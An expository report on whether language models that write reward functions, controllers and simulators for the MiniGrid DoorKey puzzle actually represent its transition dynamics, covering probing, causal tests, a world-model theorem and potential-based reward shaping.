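# Whether code-generating language models model the dynamics of the tasks they write code for

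## Background: language models that write code for tasks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write programs as well as prose. Since 2022, researchers have used them to write programs for tasks in which an agent acts and its surroundings change in response, such as stacking blocks with a robot arm, teaching a simulated animal to walk, or finding the exit in a grid puzzle. The programs often work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes OpenRUA, a system that gives a coding agent little more than a terminal and a robot's software interface. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenRUA scored 99.0% on CaP-Bench, a benchmark of robot programming.

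A human programmer who wrote such a program from scratch would need some idea of how each action affects the surroundings. Working code from a language model does not show that the model represents these effects, because its training data may have included thousands of similar programs.

### How a language model learns to write code

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, developers feed it real text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust the network's parameters θ to lower the loss

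L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the t-th token. The loss falls as the network puts more probability on what the writer really wrote. To produce new text, a computer draws one token from the network's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, put the scale at billions of parameters and several terabytes of text, and models have grown since.

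Language models learn to continue a Python function just as they learn to continue a sentence. Public repositories supply a large amount of code for this training. Developers usually then train the models further on instructions and on problems that a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests.

Suppose a game's source code breaks off after `if door.is_locked and`, and the correct continuation is `agent.carrying`. A network that gives this continuation high probability will have a low loss here. It might do so because its training data contains many similar lines, or because it internally represents what a locked door does and what unlocks it. The loss is the same either way, so an observer cannot infer from a low loss which of these the network has learned.

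### DoorKey as a Markov decision process

DoorKey is a puzzle from MiniGrid, an open-source package of grid worlds that researchers have used since 2018. A wall with a single locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent and a key start in one room, and the goal square is in the other. The agent must pick up the key, open the door and walk to the goal.

The Farama Foundation's reference page for the DoorKey environment, *Door Key*, lists seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which works the door) and done. DoorKey doesn't use drop or done. A door is open, closed or locked. *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) gives two more rules for all of MiniGrid: a tile holds at most one object, and a key unlocks a door of the same colour. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out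 of steps. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) for success and zero for failure.

Researchers describe tasks of this sort as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S, the set of states. A DoorKey state records where the agent stands, which way it faces, what it carries, where the key and goal are, and whether the door is locked.
- A, the set of actions.
- T, the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
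- R, the reward function, which gives a number for each step.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. T specifies the environment dynamics. If the agent faces the locked door with the key in its hand and toggles, T assigns probability 1 to the state in which the door is open. If its hands are empty, toggling leaves the state unchanged with probability 1.

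T can also assign probability to several outcomes. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses a version of MiniGrid in which a key, once picked up, falls to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.05.

One could write T as a table. An 8×8 grid has 31 cells where the agent can stand, counting the doorway. With four directions, a key that is on the floor or in hand, and a door that is locked or open, one layout has at most 496 states. With seven actions, that makes at most 3,472 state-action pairs. The table would be wrong if the door moved by one cell, whereas the rules above fit every layout, and a program can express them in a dozen lines.

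A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions: it gives each state an action, or a probability for each action. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define the agent's aim as the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 640 steps, an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps receives a reward of about 0.97, which is 0.80 when discounted to the start of the episode. An agent that takes 200 steps receives about 0.72, which is only 0.10 after discounting.

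DoorKey normally shows the agent only a 7×7 patch of the grid, so the agent gets a partial observation and must infer the rest of the state. The examples below assume the agent sees the whole grid.

### Three kinds of task code

A language model can write a reward function, a controller or a simulator for DoorKey. In the sketches below, `s` is the current state, `s.ahead` is what is in the cell in front of the agent, and `s.carrying` is what the agent holds.

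A **reward function** scores each step, so that a learning agent can tell how well it is doing:

```python
def reward(s_next, env_reward, seen):
    r = env_reward                      # what DoorKey itself pays
    if s_next.carrying == "key" and "key" not in seen:
        r += 0.2
        seen.add("key")
    if s_next.door == "open" and "door" not in seen:
        r += 0.25
        seen.add("door")
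    return r
```

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the function that gives these bonuses in DoorKey, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) prints it in full. Adding intermediate rewards like these is called reward shaping. The set `seen` ensures that each bonus is given only once per episode. The function checks whether the door is open, but none of its code specifies how a door gets opened.

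A **controller** is a policy in the form of a program. It chooses the actions itself, and no learning need follow:

```python
def controller(s):
    if s.door == "open":
        return step_towards(s, s.goal)
    if s.carrying != "key":
        return PICKUP if s.ahead == "key" else step_towards(s, s.key)
    return TOGGLE if s.ahead == "locked door" else step_towards(s, s.door_pos)
```

In the sketch, `step_towards` stands for an ordinary path search that returns a turn or a forward move. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes and revises MiniGrid controllers of this form. Each controller is a Python function that takes the grid and the agent's position and direction, and returns an action number. The order of the lines in the sketch reflects some knowledge of T, since the agent has to get the key before opening the door, and open the door before reaching the goal.

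A **simulator** computes the next state, which makes it a program for T itself:

```python
def simulate(s, a):
    n = copy(s)
    if a == LEFT:
        n.facing = (s.facing - 1) % 4
    elif a == RIGHT:
        n.facing = (s.facing + 1) % 4
    elif a == FORWARD and s.ahead in ("empty", "open door", "goal"):
        n.pos = s.pos_ahead
    elif a == PICKUP and s.ahead == "key" and s.carrying is None:
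        n.carrying, n.key = "key", None
    elif a == TOGGLE and s.ahead == "locked door" and s.carrying == "key":
        n.door = "open"
    return n
```

The sketch leaves out dropping the key and closing the door again. Reinforcement learning software usually wraps such a program in a function named `step()`. According to the Farama Foundation's *Env* page, this function takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal that the episode has ended. When a language model writes the simulator, researchers call the result a code world model.

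*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) includes a model-written simulator for a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The simulator closely resembles the sketch, but it lets the agent walk onto the cell where the key lies. In *BabyAI* (2018), a language-learning platform built on MiniGrid, the agent can stand only on an empty tile or in an open doorway. An agent that correctly picks up the key from an adjacent cell would never run into the mistake.

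All three kinds of program have a history in robotics, which Li and colleagues trace. In 2022, language models chose skills from a fixed list. They then moved on to writing controllers, and from 2023 they also wrote rewards and whole training worlds. Eureka, which dates from this later stage, has a model write a reward function and revise it after each round of training. In 2026, general-purpose coding agents took over much of this work, running their own programs on simulated and real robots and fixing the programs after failures.

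According to *RF-Agent* (2026), methods that use language models to write reward functions share a basic prompt, which casts the model as a "reward engineer", describes the task in words and lists variables from the environment. Such a prompt may omit T entirely and still contain strong hints about it. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a model writes functions that detect events in MiniGrid, and its instructions name the attributes `carrying` for the agent and `is_locked` for the door. A programmer who had never seen DoorKey could guess most of the puzzle from those two names.

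### How reinforcement learning turns reward into behaviour

A controller acts as soon as it runs, and a planning program can use a simulator to try out actions before taking them. A reward function has no effect until an agent trains on it, using one of a family of methods called reinforcement learning. The agent starts with a more or less random policy, acts, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward.

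Q-learning, one of the standard methods, shows the mechanism well. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, which yields a reward r and a new state s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The number α sets the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.99 and every estimate starts at zero. The first time the agent reaches the goal by chance, for a reward of 0.97, only its estimate for the last forward move changes, rising to about 0.49. The next time it makes the move just before that one, the estimate for the earlier move rises to about 0.24, because it leads to a state that now has some value. Over many episodes, value spreads backwards from the goal to the door and from the door to the key.

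Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly by raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering the probability of the rest. Proximal policy optimization, which Wang and colleagues used, is the best known of these methods.

The Q-learning update does not include the transition function T. The environment applies T, and the agent sees only samples of the result, one step at a time. An agent can therefore learn DoorKey without an explicit description of what a key does, and the author of its reward function doesn't need to write one.

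In DoorKey, the agent receives a reward only at the goal, so every estimate stays at zero until it gets there by luck. Wang and colleagues measured success over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes. Agents trained with DoorKey's own reward succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5×5 grid, but 2.3% of the time on an 8×8 grid, where reaching the goal by luck is far rarer. A shaped reward that a person had written and tuned raised the 8×8 success rate to 100%.

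Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a separate reward function, in a single attempt, for each of ten runs on the 8×8 grid. The runs averaged 58.3% success with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, which implies that most ended near complete success or near complete failure.

### The question in its two forms

One form of the question is whether a model's task code depends on a representation of T, some internal state that tracks what actions do to the environment, or only on resemblance to code from its training data. Correct code is not enough to distinguish the two. For example, DoorKey's source has been public for years, along with many programs written for it, so a model could produce a perfect DoorKey simulator without working anything out.

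The other form concerns behaviour, specifically whether the code keeps working where resemblance gives the wrong answer, as in the version with the slippery key. The simulator above fails there because it never predicts that the key will fall. The controller still works because it checks at every step what the agent is carrying and goes back for the key if necessary. This robustness can come from programming style rather than from any grasp of the altered rule.

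Six and colleagues show a real example from a run of an earlier method, POMDP Coder, on a grid with a strip of lava. The model's program looked up each cell by row and then column, as code for grids often does, but this environment stores the column first. The program also treated lava as an obstacle the agent could not enter. Because the coordinates were swapped, it misread some empty cells as lava and predicted that the agent would stay put where the recorded moves showed it walking on. Given those moves, the model inferred that the agent had walked onto lava. It removed lava from the program's list of obstacles but left the coordinates swapped. The new program happens to predict the agent's position correctly on this grid, because MiniGrid lets an agent step onto lava, which ends the episode, and the only walls form a square border that stays the same when rows and columns are swapped.

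The two forms of the question can have different answers, since a model might represent T and still write a faulty program, or write a sound one by luck. The answer matters because generated code increasingly runs in settings that the training data didn't cover, where resemblance to older code is a poor reason to trust it. It is also relevant to whether a human or machine writing a reward function can foresee what an agent trained on it will do. One function in the study by Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step in DoorKey, so fifty steps in any direction earned as much as the maximum reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

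## What it would mean for a model to represent the dynamics

Researchers often call an internal representation of an environment a "world model", but they use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists next-state predictors, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together as world models. A world model also need not capture every aspect of its environment. The claim that a language model "has a world model" of DoorKey could therefore be almost trivial or very strong. Judging it requires knowing how the model could have arrived at its code and what kind of evidence supports the claim.

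### Four origins of correct code

Suppose a language model writes a correct DoorKey simulator. It could have recalled the program, or a nearly identical one, from its training data. It could also have recombined parts of other programs. Grid movement, inventories and locked doors appear in thousands of small games, and a model can join such pieces into a new program without working out what the environment will do.

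In rule translation, the prompt describes the dynamics, perhaps in a paragraph of English, and the model turns that description into code. This takes skill with language and with Python, but the knowledge of T comes from the person who wrote the prompt. In rule inference, the model works out rules that explain observed transitions, which it either receives as a record or produces by trying out actions itself.

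The differences appear when somebody renames the objects in the environment, changes a rule, or designs an environment unlike anything in the training data.

| Origin | Objects renamed | One rule changed | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Usually fails, because the cue for the stored program is gone | The old rule appears in the code | There is nothing to reproduce |
| Recombination | Works if the structure is still recognizable | Works if the new rule resembles a common pattern | Familiar parts work, but their interactions may not |
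| Rule translation | Works | Works if the prompt includes the new rule | Works if the prompt covers all the rules |
| Rule inference | Works | Works if the observations include the changed behaviour | Works with enough observations |

Different parts of a program can come from different sources. A model might recall the code for turning left and right, translate a sentence about the door into code, and infer from a failed run that walls block movement.

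If a model performs worse when "key" is renamed "dax" and "door" is renamed "wug", this shows that it relied on the words, which is compatible with both recall and sensible use of background knowledge. A person who had never seen DoorKey would also do worse after the renaming, because they could no longer infer from the names that the key opens the door.

### A door that locks again after three steps

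Now change one rule of DoorKey, so that an opened door locks again after three steps. The simulator from the background section needs a few more lines:

```python
    # where the agent toggles the locked door:
    n.door, n.timer = "open", 3

    # at the end of simulate(), before "return n":
    if s.door == "open":
        n.timer = s.timer - 1
        if n.timer == 0:
            n.door = "locked"
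```

The state now has to include a countdown. The door can be locked, or open with three, two or one steps left, so one layout of the 8×8 grid has at most 992 states instead of 496.

A model that recalls DoorKey writes a simulator of the original environment, in which the door stays open after it is unlocked. This program is wrong about the altered environment, but a planner that uses it would still solve the puzzle. The shortest plan takes the agent through the door in the two moves after opening it, before the door locks again.

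The old controller does much worse because it heads for the door whenever the door isn't open. Once the door has locked behind the agent, the controller walks the agent back and unlocks the door from the other side. If the agent can't reach the goal in the three moves before the door locks again, it goes back and forth until the episode ends. Success at the task is a poor measure of whether a program has the dynamics right, since one program succeeds and the other fails even though neither contains the new rule.

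Recombination might well produce a working version, since timers are common in games. Any mistakes would probably come from the patterns it draws on. For instance, automatic doors in other games tend to close without locking, and some start their countdown only after the player has walked through.

If a model only translates rules into code, its output depends on which rules the prompt states. If the prompt omits the new rule, the model has no basis for writing it. Even the sentence "the door locks again after three steps" doesn't specify whether the step that opens the door counts, or what happens to an agent standing in the doorway when the time runs out. The model must guess these details, and if it guesses correctly, that isn't because of the prompt.

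The countdown makes the rule hard to infer. According to the Farama Foundation, a DoorKey observation encodes the door's state as a single number: 0 for open, 1 for closed and 2 for locked. It doesn't include how long the door has been open. A record of transitions will therefore contain steps that start with identical observations, but the door stays open in some and locks in others. A model could explain this by assuming that an open door locks at random with probability 1/3, which would match how often the door locks but get the timing wrong. To find the real rule, the model has to introduce a variable that isn't in any of the observations.

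### Behavioural, representational and causal criteria

Researchers use at least three criteria to judge whether a model represents T, which is a separate question from how the code comes about.

The behavioural criterion requires correct predictions. For example, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any estimate of the transition probabilities whose error stays below some bound ε. The error must stay below ε for all states and actions, including those a competent agent seldom meets, such as toggling the door in DoorKey with empty hands. A twenty-step run covers at most 20 of the 3,472 state-action pairs in one DoorKey layout, or 0.6%.

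This criterion can apply to the language model or to the program it writes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes language models that predict the next state themselves from those that write a program to predict it. Writing a correct program is weaker evidence that the language model represents the dynamics than predicting the states correctly, particularly if the model could run tests and fix whatever failed.

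The representational criterion concerns the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", give it a precise form. Let w be a situation in the world, α(w) the input that describes it, and f₁(α(w)) the activations partway through the network. Let φ(w) be some simplified fact about the situation, such as whether the door is locked. The activations contain a model of this fact if there is a simple function g, usually a linear one, such that

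φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every w, at least to a good approximation. Researchers find g by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations.

The function g must be simple, because a complicated enough g could compute the fact itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the fact from the input, and as emergent only if no such function can read it from the output. If a prompt includes the line "door: locked", finding "locked" in the activations with a probe shows very little. The result would be more informative if the prompt gave only a list of moves and a probe could still recover whether the door was open.

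Both conditions concern states. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet their definition without representing T. Reading "locked" from the activations doesn't show what toggling would do. To show that a network represents the dynamics, a probe would have to read the state that an action will produce, before the result appears anywhere in the text.

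A model's activations can also encode a fact that doesn't affect its output. The causal criterion therefore requires an intervention, in which researchers change the representation and check whether the output changes to match. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed this neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron affected the tone, though it didn't determine each character. In DoorKey, researchers could alter the activations so that a probe classifies a locked door as open, then see whether the model writes a forward move instead of a toggle.

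### A lookup table, a set of heuristics, and a rule that goes unused

A lookup table can meet the behavioural criterion perfectly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention a program that stores every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe with the resulting board. The program always predicts the board correctly, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. Two sequences that lead to the same board have separate entries, and changing one leaves the other as it was, because the table has no shared representation of the board on which an intervention could act.

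A table that lists the next state for each DoorKey state and action is harder to dismiss. Changing "locked" to "open" in the query changes the answer accordingly, so the table seems to pass the causal test too. But it fails the condition that the model be learned, because the input already contained the whole state. The table also covers only one layout, so a behavioural test on other layouts can expose it without inspecting its internals. Some studies of model-written simulators include a lookup table as a control.

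Local heuristics are harder to detect. Suppose a system has three: toggling in front of a door opens it, picking up puts the key in the agent's hand, and a door changes only when the agent toggles it. All three hold throughout a competent run of ordinary DoorKey, but the first is wrong for an agent without a key, and the last is wrong for the door that relocks. An intervention would change some of the system's outputs and not others, since each heuristic may depend on a different cue. For example, after a change to the representation of the door, the system might predict that the agent can walk through and still recommend toggling.

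Real networks can combine heuristics with a genuine representation. In 2022, researchers could read the state of the board from a network trained on Othello moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite later work that found the same network also relied on various brittle heuristics. They conclude that a probe which works only approximately is evidence of a world model that explains part of the system's behaviour.

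Queloz and Beckmann (2026) suggest in *Why We Care About Understanding* that we can test for understanding by looking at the pattern of errors. They argue that someone who understands a subject makes errors that follow from the limits of their assumptions, whereas someone who doesn't will fail erratically. This test can help distinguish understanding from a loose set of heuristics, but not from recall, because recalled code can also be wrong in a regular way. The recalled DoorKey simulator, for example, is consistently wrong about the relocking door.

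A system may also state a rule correctly and then not use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of the GPT-4o generation on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example of it, and equally often when asked to edit one. When asked whether a given example fitted the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for random guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

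These were older models and the study didn't involve code, but its argument about tests applies directly. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to reveal whether a person has understood. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Any human interpretation of the concept that agrees with the correct one on the keystone agrees with it everywhere. Correct answers to these questions show that a language model has understood only if its possible misunderstandings are the same as a person's. A programmer who writes a correct DoorKey simulator can surely also tell what happens when an agent toggles the door with empty hands, but we have to check whether a language model that writes one can too.

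Suppose a model correctly explains the relocking door, then writes the controller that walks back to it. Its explanation meets the behavioural criterion, but its code does not. A probe may well find the rule in the activations. The causal criterion is the most informative here, if researchers specify which output they mean. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define causality relative to a chosen aspect of the output, so the same representation could control what the model writes in English without affecting its Python.

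### The dynamics of a program and of its environment

A running program also has states that change step by step. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, defines the state of a computation as all the information that characterizes it at an instant. For an ordinary program, this includes the contents of memory and the program counter, which marks the next instruction. The review distinguishes a model that internally maintains and updates such a state from one that can only describe it in words.

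A program's execution dynamics are the rule that takes it from one of these states to the next, which is a different rule from T. A model that traces the old DoorKey simulator line by line and gets every variable right will report that `n.door` is still `"open"` four steps after the toggle. That is the variable's correct value in the program, even if the door in the environment has relocked. Similarly, a model could correctly trace the swapped coordinates in the lava program that Six and colleagues describe without learning that the environment stores the column first.

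An author can also know everything about the environment's keys and doors and still misunderstand how the program executes. The simulator begins with `n = copy(s)`, and Python's basic copy function duplicates only the outer layer of an object. If the agent's position were a list and the program changed it with `n.pos[0] += 1`, the old state would change along with the new one.

Some training data is designed specifically to help models learn how code executes. Meta's CWM, a language model not to be confused with the code world models in this report, was trained partly on Python programs that its developers had run while recording what each function did. Li, Wang and colleagues note that such data is easy to produce but does not generalize beyond executable code.

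The two kinds of dynamics coincide when the environment is itself a program. MiniGrid is an example, so a model that has its source code and traces the `step()` function correctly will get the environment's next state. A physical robot's surroundings have no source code, so in a robot task the ability to trace programs helps only with the part that is a program.

### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

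One might hope to avoid looking inside a model altogether, by proving that nothing could succeed at enough tasks without a representation of T. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for agents. It rests on four premises:

1. The environment is a Markov decision process without a specified reward or discount factor. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change over time, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state.
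2. The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. It always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
3. The goals are sequences of sub-goals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may also offer alternatives, so that completing either of two sequences is enough. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
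4. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The number δ bounds its failure rate. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

From these premises it follows that one can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

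|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a grid has no door and a slippery key that falls with probability 0.05 when the agent moves, and an observer wants to find this probability. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. Both require the agent to make the same move 100 times with the key in hand, returning to the starting state after each attempt. The first succeeds if the key falls at most k times, and the second succeeds if it falls more than k times. The agent must commit to one with its first action, which shows the observer its choice.

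An optimal agent bets on the more likely outcome. For k = 4, the chance of more than four falls is 56%, so it bets on more than four. For k = 5, the chance of at most five falls is 62%, so it bets on at most five. The observer raises k from zero until the agent switches its bet at k = 5, then divides 5 by 100 to get 0.05. An agent with a failure rate above zero may switch a little early or late, which adds to the error in this estimate.

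For P = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the bound is 0.032, which is more than half of P. Reducing it to about 0.003 requires a depth of 10,001. So an agent can meet the premises and still know little about rare events. For a transition that always or never happens, the bound is zero.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth premise. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

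The multi-step goals are necessary. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues showed that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. A single goal doesn't reveal much either. *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, a LessWrong post about a related result, considers an agent that maximizes one fixed reward. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the environment, the agent's optimal policy carries log₂ m bits for each state, where m is the number of actions. That comes to about 1,400 bits for an environment with 496 states and seven actions, the size of one DoorKey layout. Specifying exact transition probabilities would take infinitely many bits, because they are real numbers.

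*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the state, as long as δ is below one half. The extension holds even when all states look the same to the agent, an odd consequence that Cifuentes discusses. The agent can then do no better than move at random, and only its first action, the choice of bet, carries information. It may even achieve a goal without knowing it.

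The theorem therefore shows only that the policy contains the information needed to reconstruct T, which is less than the paper's title suggests. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses this information, for planning or anything else, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

### Whether a code writer meets the premises

A language model that writes one program and stops is not an agent in DoorKey. Reinforcement learning does treat each token it writes as an action, but Asperti and colleagues point out that the state in this setting is just the text so far, and no outside world changes in response. The transition function only appends the chosen token, so a theorem about it would reveal nothing about whether the model represents how doors work in DoorKey.

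A defender of the theorem could reply that the model and its programs together form an agent. For any goal, someone asks the model for a controller and runs it, so together they act as a policy that maps goals and histories to actions. If these controllers came close enough to the best possible success rate for every goal up to a large depth, the theorem would apply to the combined system. I think this reply is correct, but it doesn't establish where in that system the information is. If the prompt contained the rules of the environment, T could have come from the prompt, and the model would only have had to translate it.

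Nobody tests a code-writing model on anything like this range of goals. A controller written for one goal carries only the limited information described in the LessWrong post. OpenRUA's score on CaP-Bench is an average over a fixed set of tasks, whereas the fourth premise covers every goal up to a given depth. Ordinary DoorKey doesn't satisfy the first premise, because no action relocks an opened door, so no sequence of actions leads back to the starting state.

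The theorem applies even less directly to reward functions, since it could apply only to the agent trained on the reward function, not to the model that wrote it. The theorem is unnecessary for a simulator, since anyone can read the transition function in the code and compare it with the environment.

Coding agents that run their programs, observe the results and try again come closest. They act, and an observer could offer them the pairs of bets described above. The method needs no access to activations, so it would work on models whose developers keep the weights private. But it would not distinguish what the model had represented beforehand from what it learned during the trials.

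### Whether the difference is one of degree

Some researchers would reject the contrast between recombining patterns and representing dynamics. They hold that predicting text well is the same as compressing it, and that enough compression amounts to understanding. The training loss described in the background section is, up to a choice of units, the length of the text after it is compressed using the model's predictions. Queloz and Beckmann quote Ilya Sutskever, a leading developer of these models, who holds that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it.

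Stated formally, the view is that a good model M of data D makes the sum L(M) + L(D|M) small, where L(M) is the length of the model in bits and L(D|M) is the length of what remains of the data once the model has predicted all it can. For a long record of DoorKey transitions, a full table and the written rules both predict everything, but the rules are far shorter. Many partial tables and partly general heuristics fall between the two, with no obvious point at which pattern matching stops and understanding starts.

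*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats understanding as graded, with three tiers. In the first, a network represents a concept, such as a key, across its many appearances. In the second, it also tracks facts about the world as they change. In the highest, it replaces memorized facts with a compact mechanism that connects them.

Queloz and Beckmann accept that understanding comes in degrees, but they deny that compression alone settles what a system understands. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded two decades of planetary positions, and Johannes Kepler condensed them into three laws that capture structure in the planets' motion. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's tables by abbreviating recurring words and numerals, which would capture structure only in how Brahe wrote the positions down. The shorthand might carry over to other texts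 in the same notation, but no one could use it to predict where Venus will be.

Public grid-world code reflects both programmers' habits and the rules of the games they program. These lead to different predictions when a record of transitions is the only evidence that a door relocks. In that case, a better grasp of programmers' habits would only make the model assign more probability to the old rule.

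A defender of the gradual view can answer that training data also contains logs, bug reports and thousands of games with unusual rules, and that the shortest description of so much varied text may include general methods for working out how an unfamiliar system behaves. Queloz and Beckmann allow for this, since they hold that structure in text can be shallow or deep. The disagreement is then an empirical one about which changes to an environment leave a model's code working.

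## How much knowledge of dynamics a reward function requires

A reward function can work even if its author knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions. Agents learned DoorKey's 5×5 grid with the environment's own reward. On the 8×8 grid, they nearly always failed with that reward but succeeded with a shaped one. If a reward function contains knowledge of dynamics, that knowledge should be in the shaping.

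### Potential-based shaping

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back therefore give a total of 1, and the agent can repeat them forever, whereas it receives the reward of 100 for reaching the goal only once.

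The slides explain a solution from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and no discounting, a step forward brings in 2 and a step back costs 4, so going back and forth loses 2 each time. Over a whole episode, nearly all the potentials cancel:

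F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃) + … = −Φ(s₀),

as long as the final state has a potential of zero. Every route from s₀ receives the same total from the shaping, which therefore can't make a bad route better than a good one.

The general proof is short. Let Q*(s, a) be the true value of action a in state s, which the estimates in Q-learning approach. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ],

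where E stands for the average over the next states s′, weighted by T. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + F(s, s′) + γ maxₐ′ ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) is the true value of action a under that reward. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, shaping does not change which action is best.

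Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, other kinds of added reward can make a worse policy optimal. An author therefore needs some knowledge of the environment to be sure that shaping is safe, unless the shaping is based on a potential.

The theorem places almost no restriction on the potential Φ. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible Φ can slow learning and waste exploration, but it doesn't change the optimal policy. Given unlimited training, an agent could succeed even if Φ were random numbers. Eventual success is therefore no evidence that whoever chose Φ understood the environment. Fast learning is better evidence because it depends on how good Φ is.

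### A goal behind a wall

A potential is most useful when it equals the optimal value function V*, the discounted reward that an agent can expect from a state if it acts optimally from then on. The expected shaped reward for a single step is then

E[ R + γV*(s′) ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. An agent that compares only immediate rewards already chooses correctly.

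In the grid below, `G` is the goal and `#` is a wall. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

```
. . . . . . .
. . . . . # .
. . . . . # .
B . . . G # A
```

Cell A is two units from the goal, but the path around the wall takes eight steps. Its value is V*(A) = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, with an exponent of seven because the reward for the first step isn't discounted. Cell B is four units from the goal and four steps away, so V*(B) = 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and an agent should prefer B. A potential equal to minus the distance is −2 at A and −4 at B, so it wrongly ranks A above B.

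The two potentials also give opposite advice to an agent at A:

| Move from A | Shaping reward with Φ = −distance | Shaping reward with Φ = V* |
|---|---|---|
| Up, towards the gap | −0.7 | 0 |
| Left, into the wall | +0.2 | −0.05 |

With the distance potential, the agent does best in the short run by pushing against the wall, and each of the first three steps of the detour brings a penalty. By the theorem, the optimal policy still goes round the wall, but the agent must explore to learn that the later steps make up for the penalties.

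*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) showed that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at that potential. The distance reward therefore acts like a higher initial value estimate for A than for B, which training then has to correct.

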